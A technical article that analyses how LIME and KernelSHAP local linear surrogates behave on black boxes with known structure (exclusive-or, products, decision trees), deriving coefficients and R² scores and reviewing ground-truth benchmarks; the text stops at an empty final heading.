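# Testing local linear explanations on models with known nonlinear structure

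## How a local linear surrogate is fitted and how a test with a known answer judges it

A local linear surrogate is used to explain one prediction of a black-box model, which people can feed inputs and read outputs from but whose internal workings they can't usefully follow. An analyst generates many perturbed versions of the original input, records the black box's output for each, and fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the perturbed inputs closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In a loan decision, a positive coefficient for "income" is supposed to mean that the applicant's income raised the score by roughly that amount.

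Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin made the method standard in 2016 with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Its premise, according to the README in the LIME code repository, is that a model that is very complex as a whole can still be easy to approximate around one instance.

If two features matter only in combination, no list of separate weights describes the model well, but the fitting procedure returns one anyway. On an ordinary black box, nobody can tell when this has happened because they have no right answer to compare with. So researchers build black boxes with logic they chose themselves (an exclusive-or, a product, a curved boundary, or a rule that switches), explain individual predictions, and check the explanations against that logic.

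### Tabular LIME, step by step

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default version of LIME for tables of numbers. In the procedure below, f is the black box, d is the number of features, and x is the input whose prediction needs explaining.

1. LIME cuts the range of each feature at the quartiles of the training data, which gives four bins with a quarter of the rows in each. It stores the feature's mean and standard deviation within every bin.
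2. It generates perturbed inputs, 5,000 by default. For each feature separately it picks a bin at random, then draws a value from a bell curve with that bin's mean and standard deviation, truncated at the bin's edges.
3. It recodes each perturbed input as a row of zeros and ones. The entry zᵢⱼ is 1 if feature j of perturbed input i lies in the same bin as feature j of x, and 0 otherwise.
4. It gives perturbed input i the weight πᵢ = exp(−mᵢ / 2ν²), where mᵢ is the number of features that have left their bin. This weighting function is the kernel, and ν is its bandwidth.
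5. It fits a linear model to the black box's outputs by weighted ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients.
6. It shows the user the largest coefficients, each attached to a range, in the style of "feature 3 is between 1.5 and 7.8".

The loss that the fifth step minimises is

Σᵢ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The penalty λ is 1, the default in scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.Ridge*, the regression routine that LIME calls. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that this penalty makes virtually no difference with 5,000 samples and an ordinary bandwidth. It starts to matter when the bandwidth is small and most of the weights are close to zero. LIME may also drop features before the final fit. By default it keeps at most ten, according to its documentation.

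LIME draws each feature independently, so features that are correlated in the training data, such as height and weight, are not correlated in the perturbed inputs. LIME may therefore query the black box on combinations that were absent from the training data. The regression also receives only zeros and ones, so a perturbed value just across a bin edge counts as changed, exactly like a value at the far end of the range.

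LIME's kernel is much less local than the word "local" suggests. Its documented default bandwidth is 0.75√d, where d is the number of features. (Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75d), which is a little wider, but LIME's source code matches the documentation.) At this default, the most distant perturbed inputs, those in which every feature has changed bin, still get weight exp(−0.89), or about 0.41, whatever the value of d, compared with 1 for unchanged inputs.

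What do the coefficients then measure? Garreau and von Luxburg prove that for a bounded black box and no ridge penalty they settle, as the sample grows, on an explicit formula. The formula rearranges into something simple. Because LIME samples the features independently and the kernel is a product of one factor per feature, each coefficient equals a difference of two averages:

βⱼ = (weighted average of f where feature j stays in its bin) − (weighted average of f where it leaves)

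Both averages run over everything the other features do. That is a fine description of a feature's effect if the effect is the same whatever the others do, and a poor one if it is not. (The guarantee is also weak for small bandwidths: below about ν = 1, and with more than ten or so features, the number of samples it requires becomes impractical.)

A linear black box shows how to interpret the coefficients. Suppose that a feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that f rises by 3 for each unit of it. The four bins then have means 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. For an input in the top bin, the coefficient is 3 × (0.875 − 0.375) = 1.5, since 0.375 is the average of the other three means. It is 0.5 in the third bin, −0.5 in the second and −1.5 in the bottom bin. The coefficient changes size and sign even though the slope is constant, because it measures the difference between being in the input's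 bin and being in the others, rather than the effect of a small increase in the feature.

Users tend to do arithmetic with these coefficients, and LIME's own blog post encourages this. In its example, a text classifier gives a newsgroup message a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism. The words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so according to the post, removing both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. This subtraction is valid only if the words' effects are additive.

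The usual check on the fit is the fidelity score, a measure of how well the surrogate reproduces the black box on the perturbed inputs. LIME returns an R² for every explanation. scikit-learn defines R² as one minus the residual sum of squares over the total sum of squares, and accepts a weight for each sample. With the kernel weights, and with g(zᵢ) for the surrogate's output, that gives

R² = 1 − [Σᵢ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ))²] / [Σᵢ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²]

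where f̄ is the weighted mean of the black box's outputs. A score of 1 means a perfect reproduction, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than the constant f̄. Practitioners lean on it. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a project on energy systems, averages the local R² over its test cases and takes a high value as a sign that LIME's coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. Whether that inference holds is a separate matter, and the documentation of ELI5, a Python library for explaining models, already warns that a high score can come from a neighbourhood that is too easy or too small.

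### The version without bins, and KernelSHAP

If a user turns off binning, LIME fits the line to the feature values themselves, in units of their standard deviation, and the coefficients become slopes. Garreau and von Luxburg credit Agarwal and colleagues (2021) with showing that these explanations are close to those of gradient methods, which measure how fast the output changes with each feature at x.

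When LIME doesn't bin the features, it draws perturbed values from a Gaussian and weights them with a Gaussian kernel. The product of the two is also Gaussian in shape, so the weighted sample is a Gaussian cloud. The least-squares slope for feature j is then the covariance of that feature with f divided by the feature's variance. If f is differentiable, integration by parts shows that this ratio equals the average of ∂f/∂xⱼ over the cloud. The coefficient is therefore a smoothed gradient, and it approaches the gradient at x as the cloud shrinks around x.

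The width and location of the cloud therefore matter. *OptiLIME* (2020) illustrates the effect of width on a curve with one feature, a polynomial fitted to 20 points from y = x·sin(x) + 10. A narrow kernel gives distant points so little weight that they barely affect the fit. If the kernel is too wide, the line may no longer follow the curve in the neighbourhood it is meant to describe.

Unless the user sets the option sample_around_instance, LIME centres its samples on the mean of the training data rather than on x, and relies on the kernel to pull the fit towards x. This pull is weak. Multiplying the sampling density by the kernel, both of which are bell curves, puts the centre of the weighted samples a fraction 1/(1 + ν²) of the way from the data mean to x. At the default bandwidth, that is 47% of the way with two features and 15% with ten. A user who turns off the bins and changes nothing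 else therefore gets the black box's average slope around a point between the data mean and x, usually nearer the mean.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, is also a weighted linear fit, and Garreau and von Luxburg describe its least-squares problem as very close to LIME's. They name two differences: KernelSHAP has no bins, and its weights serve another purpose. Here zⱼ = 1 means that feature j keeps its actual value and zⱼ = 0 that it takes a baseline value, such as zero or a draw from background data. A row with k of the d features present has the weight

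(d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The expression is infinite for k = 0 and k = d, which forces the surrogate to agree exactly with the black box at the baseline and at x. In between, the formula gives a row with a single feature present as much weight as a row with a single feature missing, so closeness to x plays no part.

Lundberg and Lee chose the weights so that the coefficients equal Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a total among players. If the features start at the baseline and switch to their actual values one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is the change in output when it switches, averaged over all possible orders. The Shapley values always sum to the difference between f(x) and the baseline output.

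### What counts as the right answer

In a test with a known answer, the researcher builds a rule into a black box or into the data used to train one. The researcher then runs the explainer on individual inputs and scores each explanation against an answer derived from the rule. Deriving that answer is difficult because a rule such as "a or b but not both" does not specify feature weights. Researchers have done it in at least six ways.

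The least demanding known answer is the set of features that the rule uses. *s-LIME* (2022) treats agreement with this gold-standard set as a second sense of "fidelity", beside the surrogate's closeness to the black box near x. Only agreement with the set requires knowing the rule. Another answer is the gradient of f at x. A third is the change in output when a feature is set to a baseline value. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) derives its benchmark's reference weights this way, usually with a baseline of 0. A fourth is each feature's Shapley share. A fifth is causal responsibility, which gives a feature 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other features that have to change before changing this one alters the output. A sixth is the interaction itself, the term in the formula that belongs to no single feature.

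Exclusive-or is enough to make them conflict. Suppose the black box takes two features, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and computes a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0) both give an output of 0. One explanation gives both features weight 0, and another gives both weight −1.

| Kind of answer | Right answer at (1, 1) | Weights (0, 0) | Weights (−1, −1) |
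| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features used | a and b | fail | pass |
| Gradient | −1 and −1 | fail | pass |
| Replacement by baseline | −1 and −1 | fail | pass |
| Shapley shares | 0 and 0 | pass | fail |
| Causal responsibility | 1 and 1 | fail | pass, ignoring sign |
| Interaction term | −2 on the product ab | fail | fail |

The Shapley row differs from the others. Switching a to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if a switches first, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if b has already switched. These changes of +1 and −1 average to 0, and by symmetry b also gets 0, so KernelSHAP's two zeros are what its definition requires. Someone who reads those zeros will still conclude that neither feature made any difference, although changing either one would flip the output. An explanation can therefore pass a test under its method's own definition and still mislead, while a failure under another definition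 may only show that the method was designed to compute something else.

Two tests can use the same name for their known answers but define them differently. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, also measure how the output changes when a feature changes, but for tabular data they lower the feature by a hundredth of its range, whereas Lee and colleagues usually set it to 0. The small step is meant to keep the altered input within the range the black box was trained on and to avoid the choice of a baseline. Suppose a feature raises the output until the feature reaches 0.5 and has no effect beyond that. At 0.9, the small step changes nothing, so the right answer is "no effect". If the feature is set to 0 instead, its whole contribution disappears and the right answer is "large effect". The small step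 is close to a gradient, while setting the feature to a baseline is nearer to what most people mean by its contribution.

### Truth about the data and truth about the model

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues draw another distinction, which applies to all six kinds. An answer can describe either the process that generated the data, meaning which features determine the true label, or the model, meaning which features its output depends on. Suppose that the labels follow a XOR b, and that a third column, c, copies a in every training row. A network can reach perfect accuracy using only b and c. An explanation that names b and c then describes the network correctly but not the process that generated the data. Since a local surrogate is meant to describe the black box, it should be judged against the answer about the model.

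Much of the earlier work nonetheless scores explanations against the data. OpenXAI, an evaluation toolkit, includes a synthetic-data generator whose reference answers are proven to hold for the most accurate possible model. Lee and colleagues object that these answers are not guaranteed to hold for the imperfect models that training produces. They connect this to the Rashomon effect, where very different models can fit the same data about equally well.

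The reference answer in a test can be fitted in much the same way as the explanation it judges, as in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods* by Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020). One of their data sets has 54 invented loan applications with three features (job situation, credit score and debt ratio), each coded as a small whole number. An applicant with a job gets the loan if 8(x₁ − 2)² + 3x₂³ − x₃⁴ + 4 is at least 32. They trained networks on this data set and on two larger ones about household travel, then used LIME to explain the networks. To get the reference answer, they selected the points most similar to the input from the data their equations had generated, and fitted a ridge regression with LIME's own settings.

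That puts the reference in the same units as the explanation, which is convenient, but it also makes the reference a local linear fit. If a linear fit hides an interaction, both the reference and the explanation will miss it, and the explanation can still score well. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make a related complaint, that ground truth tailored to LIME depends on assuming LIME's explanations are correct. Such a test can still detect whether LIME's invented neighbours lead to a different line from the real ones.

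### Hand-built and trained black boxes

When an explanation of a trained network disagrees with the planted rule, the explanation may be wrong about the network, or it may be accurate and the network may never have learned the rule. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) calls this ambiguity the blame problem and finds it in every category of evaluation it reviews except the one that takes its ground truth from interpretable models.

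High accuracy does not guarantee that a network follows the known rule at the perturbed inputs LIME uses to fit its line. The networks of Amiri and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the loans, 96% and 97% on one travel set, and 82% on the other. On the travel sets, Amiri and colleagues gave LIME only inputs that the networks classified correctly, but a network that is right at an input x can still depart from the rule all around it.

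Lee and colleagues avoid training by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each computes a chosen function exactly, and they pair every network with synthetic data. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks, with three hidden layers of 100 units, on the same data, and scored explanations of 1,000 test inputs in each of five trials. One pair of networks tests "pertinent negatives", cases where a feature value of zero is itself informative, such as a heart rate of zero. LIME, with a plain linear regression as its surrogate, had a mean squared error of 0.000 against the reference weights on the hand-built network. On the trained networks the error was 0.247 and varied widely from trial to trial. The trained networks also had a prediction error of 1.100 on this task, while the hand-built one had none, so training is a more likely cause of the difference than a weakness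 in LIME. If the researchers had tested only the trained networks, they might have attributed the error to LIME.

Lee and colleagues concede that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to networks in use. The construction can also interfere with the test. On a task where some features cancel others, Integrated Gradients, which uses the network's internal gradients, had a larger error on the hand-built network (0.175) than on the trained ones (0.060). The researchers suspect that their design pushes the gradients in the hidden layers to zero. LIME and KernelSHAP avoid this problem because they use only inputs and outputs. Two networks that compute the same function therefore get the same explanation, up to sampling noise, and the black box for testing these two methods can be a one-line formula in code instead of a network.

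Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead keep the trained network and compute the right answer from it, by changing a feature and recording how the network's output responds. This answer is well defined even if the network learned the rule badly, so any mismatch is the explanation's fault, not the network's. However, the researcher no longer knows the structure behind the answer, so it is harder to tell which interaction or boundary made an explanation wrong.

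Whichever black box a researcher picks, the test also needs a linear one as a control. A surrogate may fail on exclusive-or because of the interaction, but it may also fail because of too few samples, too strong a penalty, or coefficients in different units from those used in the scoring. A linear surrogate can match a linear black box exactly, so any error there comes from the set-up. Garreau and von Luxburg show theoretically that tabular LIME's coefficients for a linear function are proportional to the function's own, and that features the black box ignores get zero, apart from sampling noise.

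Lee and colleagues tested LIME on a hand-built weighted sum of ten features, where its error was 0.000, and on the trained copies, where it was 0.001. When they swapped in lasso regression, whose penalty pushes small coefficients to zero, the error on the hand-built network rose to 0.005. That error is tiny, but nonlinearity can't have caused any of it because the network is linear. A mismatch in units can have a much larger effect, as the feature with slope 3 shows. Tabular LIME gives it 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.5 depending on the bin. All four values are correct by the method's own definition, but a scoring rule that compares them with 3 will mark them all wrong.

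## Exclusive-or and products of two features, computed exactly

A linear surrogate averages each feature's effect over the values of the other features, so it should be inaccurate when that effect depends on another feature. We can calculate the error exactly by hand for an exclusive-or and for a product of two features.

### The large-sample formula

For the binned version of LIME the tool is Theorem 1 of *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. Let p be the number of bins per feature, 4 by default, and let w = exp(−1/2ν²). The kernel multiplies a perturbed input's weight by w for every feature that has left its bin. Averaged over a feature's bins, this factor is c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p)w. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that with enough perturbed inputs the coefficient of feature j comes close to

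βⱼ = c⁻ᵈ { [p²c² / (pc − 1)] · E[π zⱼ f] − [pc / (pc − 1)] · E[π f] }

where E is the average over LIME's perturbed inputs. This is the earlier difference between two averages, before any rearranging.

The theorem requires a bounded black box, no ridge penalty, an explained input within the range of the training data, and enough perturbed inputs. For two features, outputs between −1 and 1, LIME's default bandwidth, and a tolerance of 0.1 with 95% probability, "enough" is about 10¹⁶ samples, while LIME draws 5,000. However, this is a worst-case bound and far too conservative. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, LIME's coefficients at 5,000 samples agreed closely with the formula.

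Their Proposition 5 covers black boxes that multiply one function per feature, f = f₁(x₁) · f₂(x₂) · … · f_d(x_d). Rearranged, it becomes

βⱼ = (average of fⱼ in x's bin − average of fⱼ in the other bins) × (product of mₖ over all other features k)

where mₖ is the kernel-weighted average of the factor fₖ. Suppose that f = x₁x₂ and both features are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with x in the top bin of each. The first bracket is 0.875 − 0.375 = 0.5, the second is 0.546 at the default bandwidth, and each coefficient is 0.27. Only the first bracket belongs to feature j. If the other factors average out to nearly zero, the coefficient is nearly zero too, however strongly the output depends on feature j.

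### Exclusive-or with quartile bins

Exclusive-or is the extreme case. Let s(xⱼ) be +1 if feature j is above its median and −1 if it is below, and let the black box be f = s(x₁) · s(x₂). The output is +1 when both features are on the same side of their medians and −1 otherwise, which is exclusive-or with relabelled outputs. (With outputs of 0 and 1, the coefficients would be half as large and R² would stay the same.) Both features of the input x are above their medians, so f(x) = 1, and moving either one below its median lowers the output by 2.

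The numbers that follow are a fresh calculation from the formula, not results from the paper.

1. In x's own bin, s is 1. Of the three other bins, one is also in the upper half and two are in the lower half, so s averages (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3 there. The first bracket is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3.
2. Over all four bins, with weight 1 on x's bin and w on each of the others, s averages m = (1 + w − 2w)/(1 + 3w) = (1 − w)/(1 + 3w).
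3. Multiplying the two gives β₁ = β₂ = 4(1 − w) / [3(1 + 3w)].
4. For R², the weighted share of perturbed inputs that stay in x's bin is 1/(1 + 3w), so each column of zeros and ones has variance 3w/(1 + 3w)². The surrogate therefore accounts for a variance of 2β² · 3w/(1 + 3w)². The output has variance 1 − m⁴, because its square is always 1 and its mean is m². R² is the ratio of these two variances.

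The result depends on the bandwidth, so the table lists it for both the paper's default (ν² = 0.75d) and the narrower bandwidth in LIME's source code (ν² = 0.5625d).

| Features | ν² | w | Each coefficient | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.5 (paper) | 0.717 | 0.120 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 1.125 (software) | 0.641 | 0.164 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 7.5 (paper) | 0.936 | 0.023 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 5.625 (software) | 0.915 | 0.030 | 0.0004 |

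With two features and the software's bandwidth, LIME gives each feature a weight of 0.16, although moving either one across its median would change the black box's output by 2. At x, the surrogate predicts 0.23 and the black box outputs 1.

It would be a mistake to treat the 0.16 as a faint detection of the interaction. It exists only because the kernel favours x's bin, which tilts m slightly away from zero. If every perturbed input had the same weight, w would be 1 and both coefficients would be exactly 0. (Each further factor in the product would multiply the coefficient by another m, so parity over three or more conditions fares worse still.)

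In the other three quadrants the calculation is the same up to a sign, and both coefficients equal 0.16 times f(x). In every explanation, therefore, both features weakly support the model's output. No single explanation contains the interaction, but an analyst who compared many would notice that a high x₁ counts in favour of +1 when x₂ is high and against it when x₂ is low.

The ten-feature rows describe the same black box with eight extra columns that it ignores. Garreau and von Luxburg's result that ignored features get a coefficient of zero holds for any bounded black box, not only a linear one. The extra columns affect the formula only through the default bandwidth, which grows with the number of columns and so pushes w towards 1.

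With ten features and 5,000 samples, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.033, slightly more than the true value of 0.030 for the two features the black box uses. The coefficients of the other eight features vary around zero with the same standard error, so at least one of the two largest coefficients will usually belong to a feature the black box ignores. It would take about 150,000 samples for the coefficients of the two real features to be five standard errors above zero. With only two features in total, 5,000 samples are enough.

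Without a penalty, narrowing the kernel raises the two-feature coefficient to 0.82 at ν = 0.5 (R² of 0.32) and 1.31 at ν = 0.3 (R² of 0.65). As ν shrinks to zero, the coefficient approaches 4/3 and R² approaches 2/3. The limits are no higher because one of the three bins outside x's own is also in the upper half, so moving a feature into it doesn't change the output.

Garreau and von Luxburg state that all coefficients go to zero as ν does, but their formula does not give this result for exclusive-or. In running software, however, the coefficients do go to zero. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), an earlier analysis restricted to linear black boxes, points out that with a tiny bandwidth only perturbed inputs in x's own bins keep any weight, leaving only a constant to fit. At ν = 0.1, a perturbed input with even one feature outside x's bin weighs less than 10⁻²¹, and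 LIME's default penalty then shrinks the coefficients to zero. Small bandwidths are therefore useful only down to a certain limit.

### Thresholds away from the median

Median thresholds make exclusive-or nearly invisible, and other thresholds can produce a worse result. Suppose the black box is the same but both thresholds are at the upper quartile, so that s is +1 in the top bin and −1 in the other three. For an input in the top bin of both features, the output is again +1. Moving either feature out of its top bin changes the output to −1, so being in the top bin raises the output by 2 at this input.

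Proposition 5 gives a first bracket of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a weighted average of m = (1 − 3w)/(1 + 3w). At the software's default bandwidth, each coefficient is −0.63 with two features and −0.93 with ten. These negative coefficients in LIME's explanation mean that each feature being in its top bin lowers the output, but at x it raises the output. The coefficients are far too large to be noise, and R² is higher than before, at 0.18 with two features and 0.36 with ten.

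The coefficient has the wrong sign because it averages over all the perturbed inputs. In most of them the other feature has left its top bin, and there a high value of the first feature lowers the output, so the coefficient is accurate for the sample as a whole. It turns positive only when w falls below 1/3, which requires a bandwidth under about 0.67. We know the correct sign for this exclusive-or, and the default bandwidths, 1.06 for two features and 2.37 for ten, are too large to produce it. Garreau and von Luxburg call it worrying that a coefficient's sign can change with the bandwidth, and they show this happening on a model trained on wine data.

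### A smooth product without bins

Bins and a wide kernel cause part of the trouble with exclusive-or. The smooth product f = x₁x₂ shows what an interaction does without either.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simplified version of LIME called C-LIME. It draws perturbed inputs from a Gaussian centred on the explained input, weights them equally, and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares, without binning the features or penalising the coefficients. Each slope is again a covariance divided by a variance, and is therefore a smoothed gradient.

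Applying this to the product takes a few lines. Let the explained input be (a, b) and let σ be the width of the cloud. A perturbed input is (a + σu, b + σv), where u and v are independent standard Gaussian draws, and the output is

x₁x₂ = ab + σbu + σav + σ²uv

The last term is uncorrelated with both u and v, so the regression ignores it. The slopes are b for x₁ and a for x₂, exactly the gradient at (a, b). The two linear terms have a combined variance of σ²(a² + b²) and the leftover term has variance σ⁴. Dividing the first by the total gives

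R² = (a² + b²) / (a² + b² + σ²)

| Explained input | σ | Slopes | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | any | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.67 |
| (2, 2) | 0.5 | 2 and 2 | 0.97 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 and 2 | 0.67 |

The function f has the same formula and the same interaction strength everywhere. With σ = 0.5, the surrogate's root-mean-square error is σ² = 0.25 at both (0, 0) and (2, 2). The scores differ because R² measures error relative to total variation, and near (2, 2) the output varies a lot in ways that a linear model captures. Widening the cloud lowers the score without changing the slopes.

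These explanations are exact when only one feature changes, because the product is a straight line in x₁ when x₂ is held fixed. From (2, 2), the surrogate correctly predicts that setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 2 × 2 = 4. When both features change, its error is the product of the two changes. Setting both to 0 gives a predicted output of 4 − 4 − 4 = −4, but the true output is 0. LIME's blog post recommends the same kind of subtraction for words.

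The explanation at (0, 0) is also correct for changes to a single feature, because changing either feature alone, by any amount, leaves the output at 0. Its R² of 0 is therefore a valid warning only for someone who plans to change both features.

These results assume that the cloud of samples is centred on the explained input, which LIME does only if the user asks for it. Suppose that both features are standardised and a user turns off the bins but keeps the other defaults. At (2, 2) the slopes are then 0.94 instead of 2, with an R² of 0.77. Adding eight columns that the model ignores lowers the slopes to 0.30 and R² to 0.18. The R² of 0.77 measures the fit around a point about halfway to the data mean, so a user can't tell from it that the slopes are less than half their correct values at (2, 2).

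### Is leaving out the interaction an error?

At (2, 2) with σ = 0.5 and LIME's sampling option set correctly, the explanation has a score of 0.97. It gives the user two slopes but doesn't indicate that the features interact. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether this is a failure.

LIME's inventors never promised more than this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, require an explanation to match the model's behaviour in the vicinity of the input. They say that complete faithfulness is often impossible short of describing the whole model. They also concede that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest estimating the faithfulness on the perturbed inputs and showing it to the user. By that standard the slopes at (2, 2) are a correct answer to a narrow question, and 0.97 is an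 honest report of how little they leave out nearby. (The software computes the score, but the display options in LIME's documentation cover the predicted values and not the score, so a user has to go and look for it.)

A theorem in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) supports this modest reading. If an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any model of its type could achieve over the whole input space. The proof builds this second neighbourhood along the straight line to the input where the explanation does worst, and it assumes nothing about the black box. For the product on a square from −3 to 3, every linear function is off by at least 9 at one of the four corners. The surrogate from (2, 2) is off by 25 at (−3, −3). Every linear explanation of a nonlinear model must fail somewhere,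 so failing far from x can't count against one explanation in particular.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) take the opposing view in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, arguing that an explanation can be faithful and still tell the user almost nothing. They compare two sets of functions. The first contains every function that the black box might be and that agrees with its prediction at x. The second contains only the functions from the first set that would also get the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set has lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random noise.

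They prove that gradients are uninformative when all one knows is that the black box is differentiable, but become informative if it is also known to have small gradients and low curvature. For example, the product x₁x₂ has the same output and gradient at (2, 2) as x₁x₂ + k(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 2) for any number k, so the gradient alone is compatible with an interaction of any strength, in either direction. A known limit on curvature would limit k.

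LIME's defenders can reply that Günther and colleagues analyse the raw gradient, whereas LIME also returns a score. The score does help. In this family R² is 8/(8 + (1 + k)²σ²), so a user who knew the family and saw 0.97 could work out the interaction's strength, though not its sign. But a real user doesn't know the family. Consider

h(x) = x₁²/2 + 4x₂ − x₂²/2 − 4

This model is additive, so its features don't interact. At (2, 2) its output is 4, the same as the product's. C-LIME gives both functions slopes of 2 and 2, the same intercept and, for every σ, the same R². The fits match because the two functions differ from their shared linear part by surfaces of the same shape, one turned 45 degrees from the other, and a round Gaussian cloud is the same in every direction. But raising x₁ by 1 gives 6 for the product and 6.5 for h, and raising both features by 1 gives 9 and 8. So from C-LIME's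 slopes, intercept and R², a user can tell that the function is nonlinear near (2, 2) but not whether the features interact.

Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations are meaningless unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable around x. That seems too strong for someone who wants to know what a small change in one feature would do. The slopes at (2, 2) give the correct answer, which is useful even if it rules out few functions. But the criticism is right for someone who wants to know how the model combines its features or what happens when several change together, even if the explanation has a high score.

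The defence that LIME claims only local accuracy holds for the product, because the slopes are correct near (2, 2), but not for tabular LIME's default explanation of the exclusive-or. Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to describe how the black box behaves in the vicinity of x. A weight of 0.16 for a change of 2, or of −0.63 for a feature that raises the output, does not meet that standard.

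## Boxes, decision trees and the surrogate's own bins

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 40,000, and gives the same output to all inputs with the same test results. Its output is therefore constant on rectangles when there are two features and on boxes when there are more. Tabular LIME also divides the inputs into boxes, because it cuts every feature at its quartiles. Here, "cell" means one of LIME's boxes, formed by taking one bin from each feature. The tree's splits rarely fall on LIME's bin edges, and some errors in LIME's explanations of trees come from its bins and the way it measures distance between them, not from the shape of the tree.

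### A single box

Suppose that a black box outputs 1 inside one box and 0 everywhere else. An input is in the box if it is in the right interval on every feature, so the output is a product of one function per feature and Proposition 5 applies. Garreau and von Luxburg derive the coefficients for a box that lies within a single cell. With four bins per feature, and with w again as the factor by which the kernel cuts a perturbed input's weight for each feature that leaves its bin, they are

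βⱼ = s · wᵐ / (1 + 3w)ᵈ⁻¹ if x is in the box's bin on feature j

βⱼ = −s · wᵐ⁻¹ / [3(1 + 3w)ᵈ⁻¹] if it is not

Here m is the number of features on which x is outside the box's bin, and s is the share of LIME's draws from the cell that land in the box. For two features, the software's default bandwidth (w = 0.641) and a box that fills its cell, the formula gives these values:

| Position of x | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
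| --- | --- | --- |
| In the box | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| In the box's bin on x₁ only | 0.22 | −0.11 |
| In neither of the box's bins | −0.07 | −0.07 |

An input can line up with the box on x₁ but be at the far end of the range of x₂. The output there is 0, and changing x₁ alone can't alter it. LIME still gives x₁ a coefficient of 0.22, 64% of the coefficient it gives inside the box. The kernel doesn't account for how far x₂ is from the box's bin, so the box gets the same weight wherever the input is along the strip.

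Garreau and von Luxburg expect such artefacts to be less visible with many features, because an input rarely lines up with a box on most of them. But a shallow tree uses only a few features for each output. If the box restricts just two of ten features, the other eight drop out of the formula but still widen the default kernel, which raises w to 0.915. An input that lines up with the box only on x₁ then keeps 92% of the coefficient.

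### From one box to a tree

LIME's coefficients for a sum of two functions are the sums of their separate coefficients, apart from sampling noise and the small effect of the penalty. This is enough to handle a tree, which is a sum of boxes, each multiplied by its output. Garreau and von Luxburg cut the tree's boxes along LIME's bin edges until every piece fits in one cell, and add up the pieces' coefficients. The same method works for a random forest, which averages many trees.

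Over 100 runs, LIME's coefficients matched the theory on trees of depth 3, trained on evenly spread data to predict either the sum of the features or the sum of their squares. One of these trees had 20 features to choose from. A tree of depth 3 makes at most seven splits, so it ignores at least 13 of those features, and their coefficients should be zero. These zeros describe the tree correctly but don't reflect the data, where all 20 features matter equally to the sum.

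To show the artefact, they trained a tree with two features on a function with a single bump, using data spread evenly over the square from −10 to 10, and explained its predictions for three inputs. The coefficients were high for the input near the bump, as they should be. But the first feature's coefficient was also high for the other two inputs, which lined up with the bump even though they were far from it.

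Where a split falls within a bin matters too. If a tree splits once, on a feature spread evenly from 0 to 1, and outputs 1 above the split and 0 below it, the coefficient is the average output in the input's own bin minus the average over the other three bins.

| Bin of the explained input | Split at 0.5, a bin edge | Split at 0.625, mid-bin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.25 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
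| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

If the tree's split is on a bin edge, the sign of the surrogate's weight shows which side of the split the input is on. If the split is at 0.625, inputs at 0.55 and 0.7 fall in the same bin, so both get a weight of 0.17 and a surrogate prediction of 0.5, although the tree outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

Deeper trees add interactions to these problems. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) used a known decision tree to generate data with eight features, then trained a random forest and a gradient-boosted model on it. They ran LIME on one input from each of the tree's six leaves. LIME found the three features that the tree uses globally, but missed how the locally important features differ between leaves.

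A test on trained models can't rule out that the forest learned those local splits badly, but LIME's averaging would weaken their effect on the explanation even if it had learned them well. Suppose a tree uses x₃ only when x₁ and x₂ are both above their medians. With eight features and the default bandwidth, 26% of the weighted perturbed inputs meet both conditions, so x₃ gets about a quarter of the coefficient it would get if the tree always used it. This happens even when the explained input meets both conditions.

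### One explanation per cell

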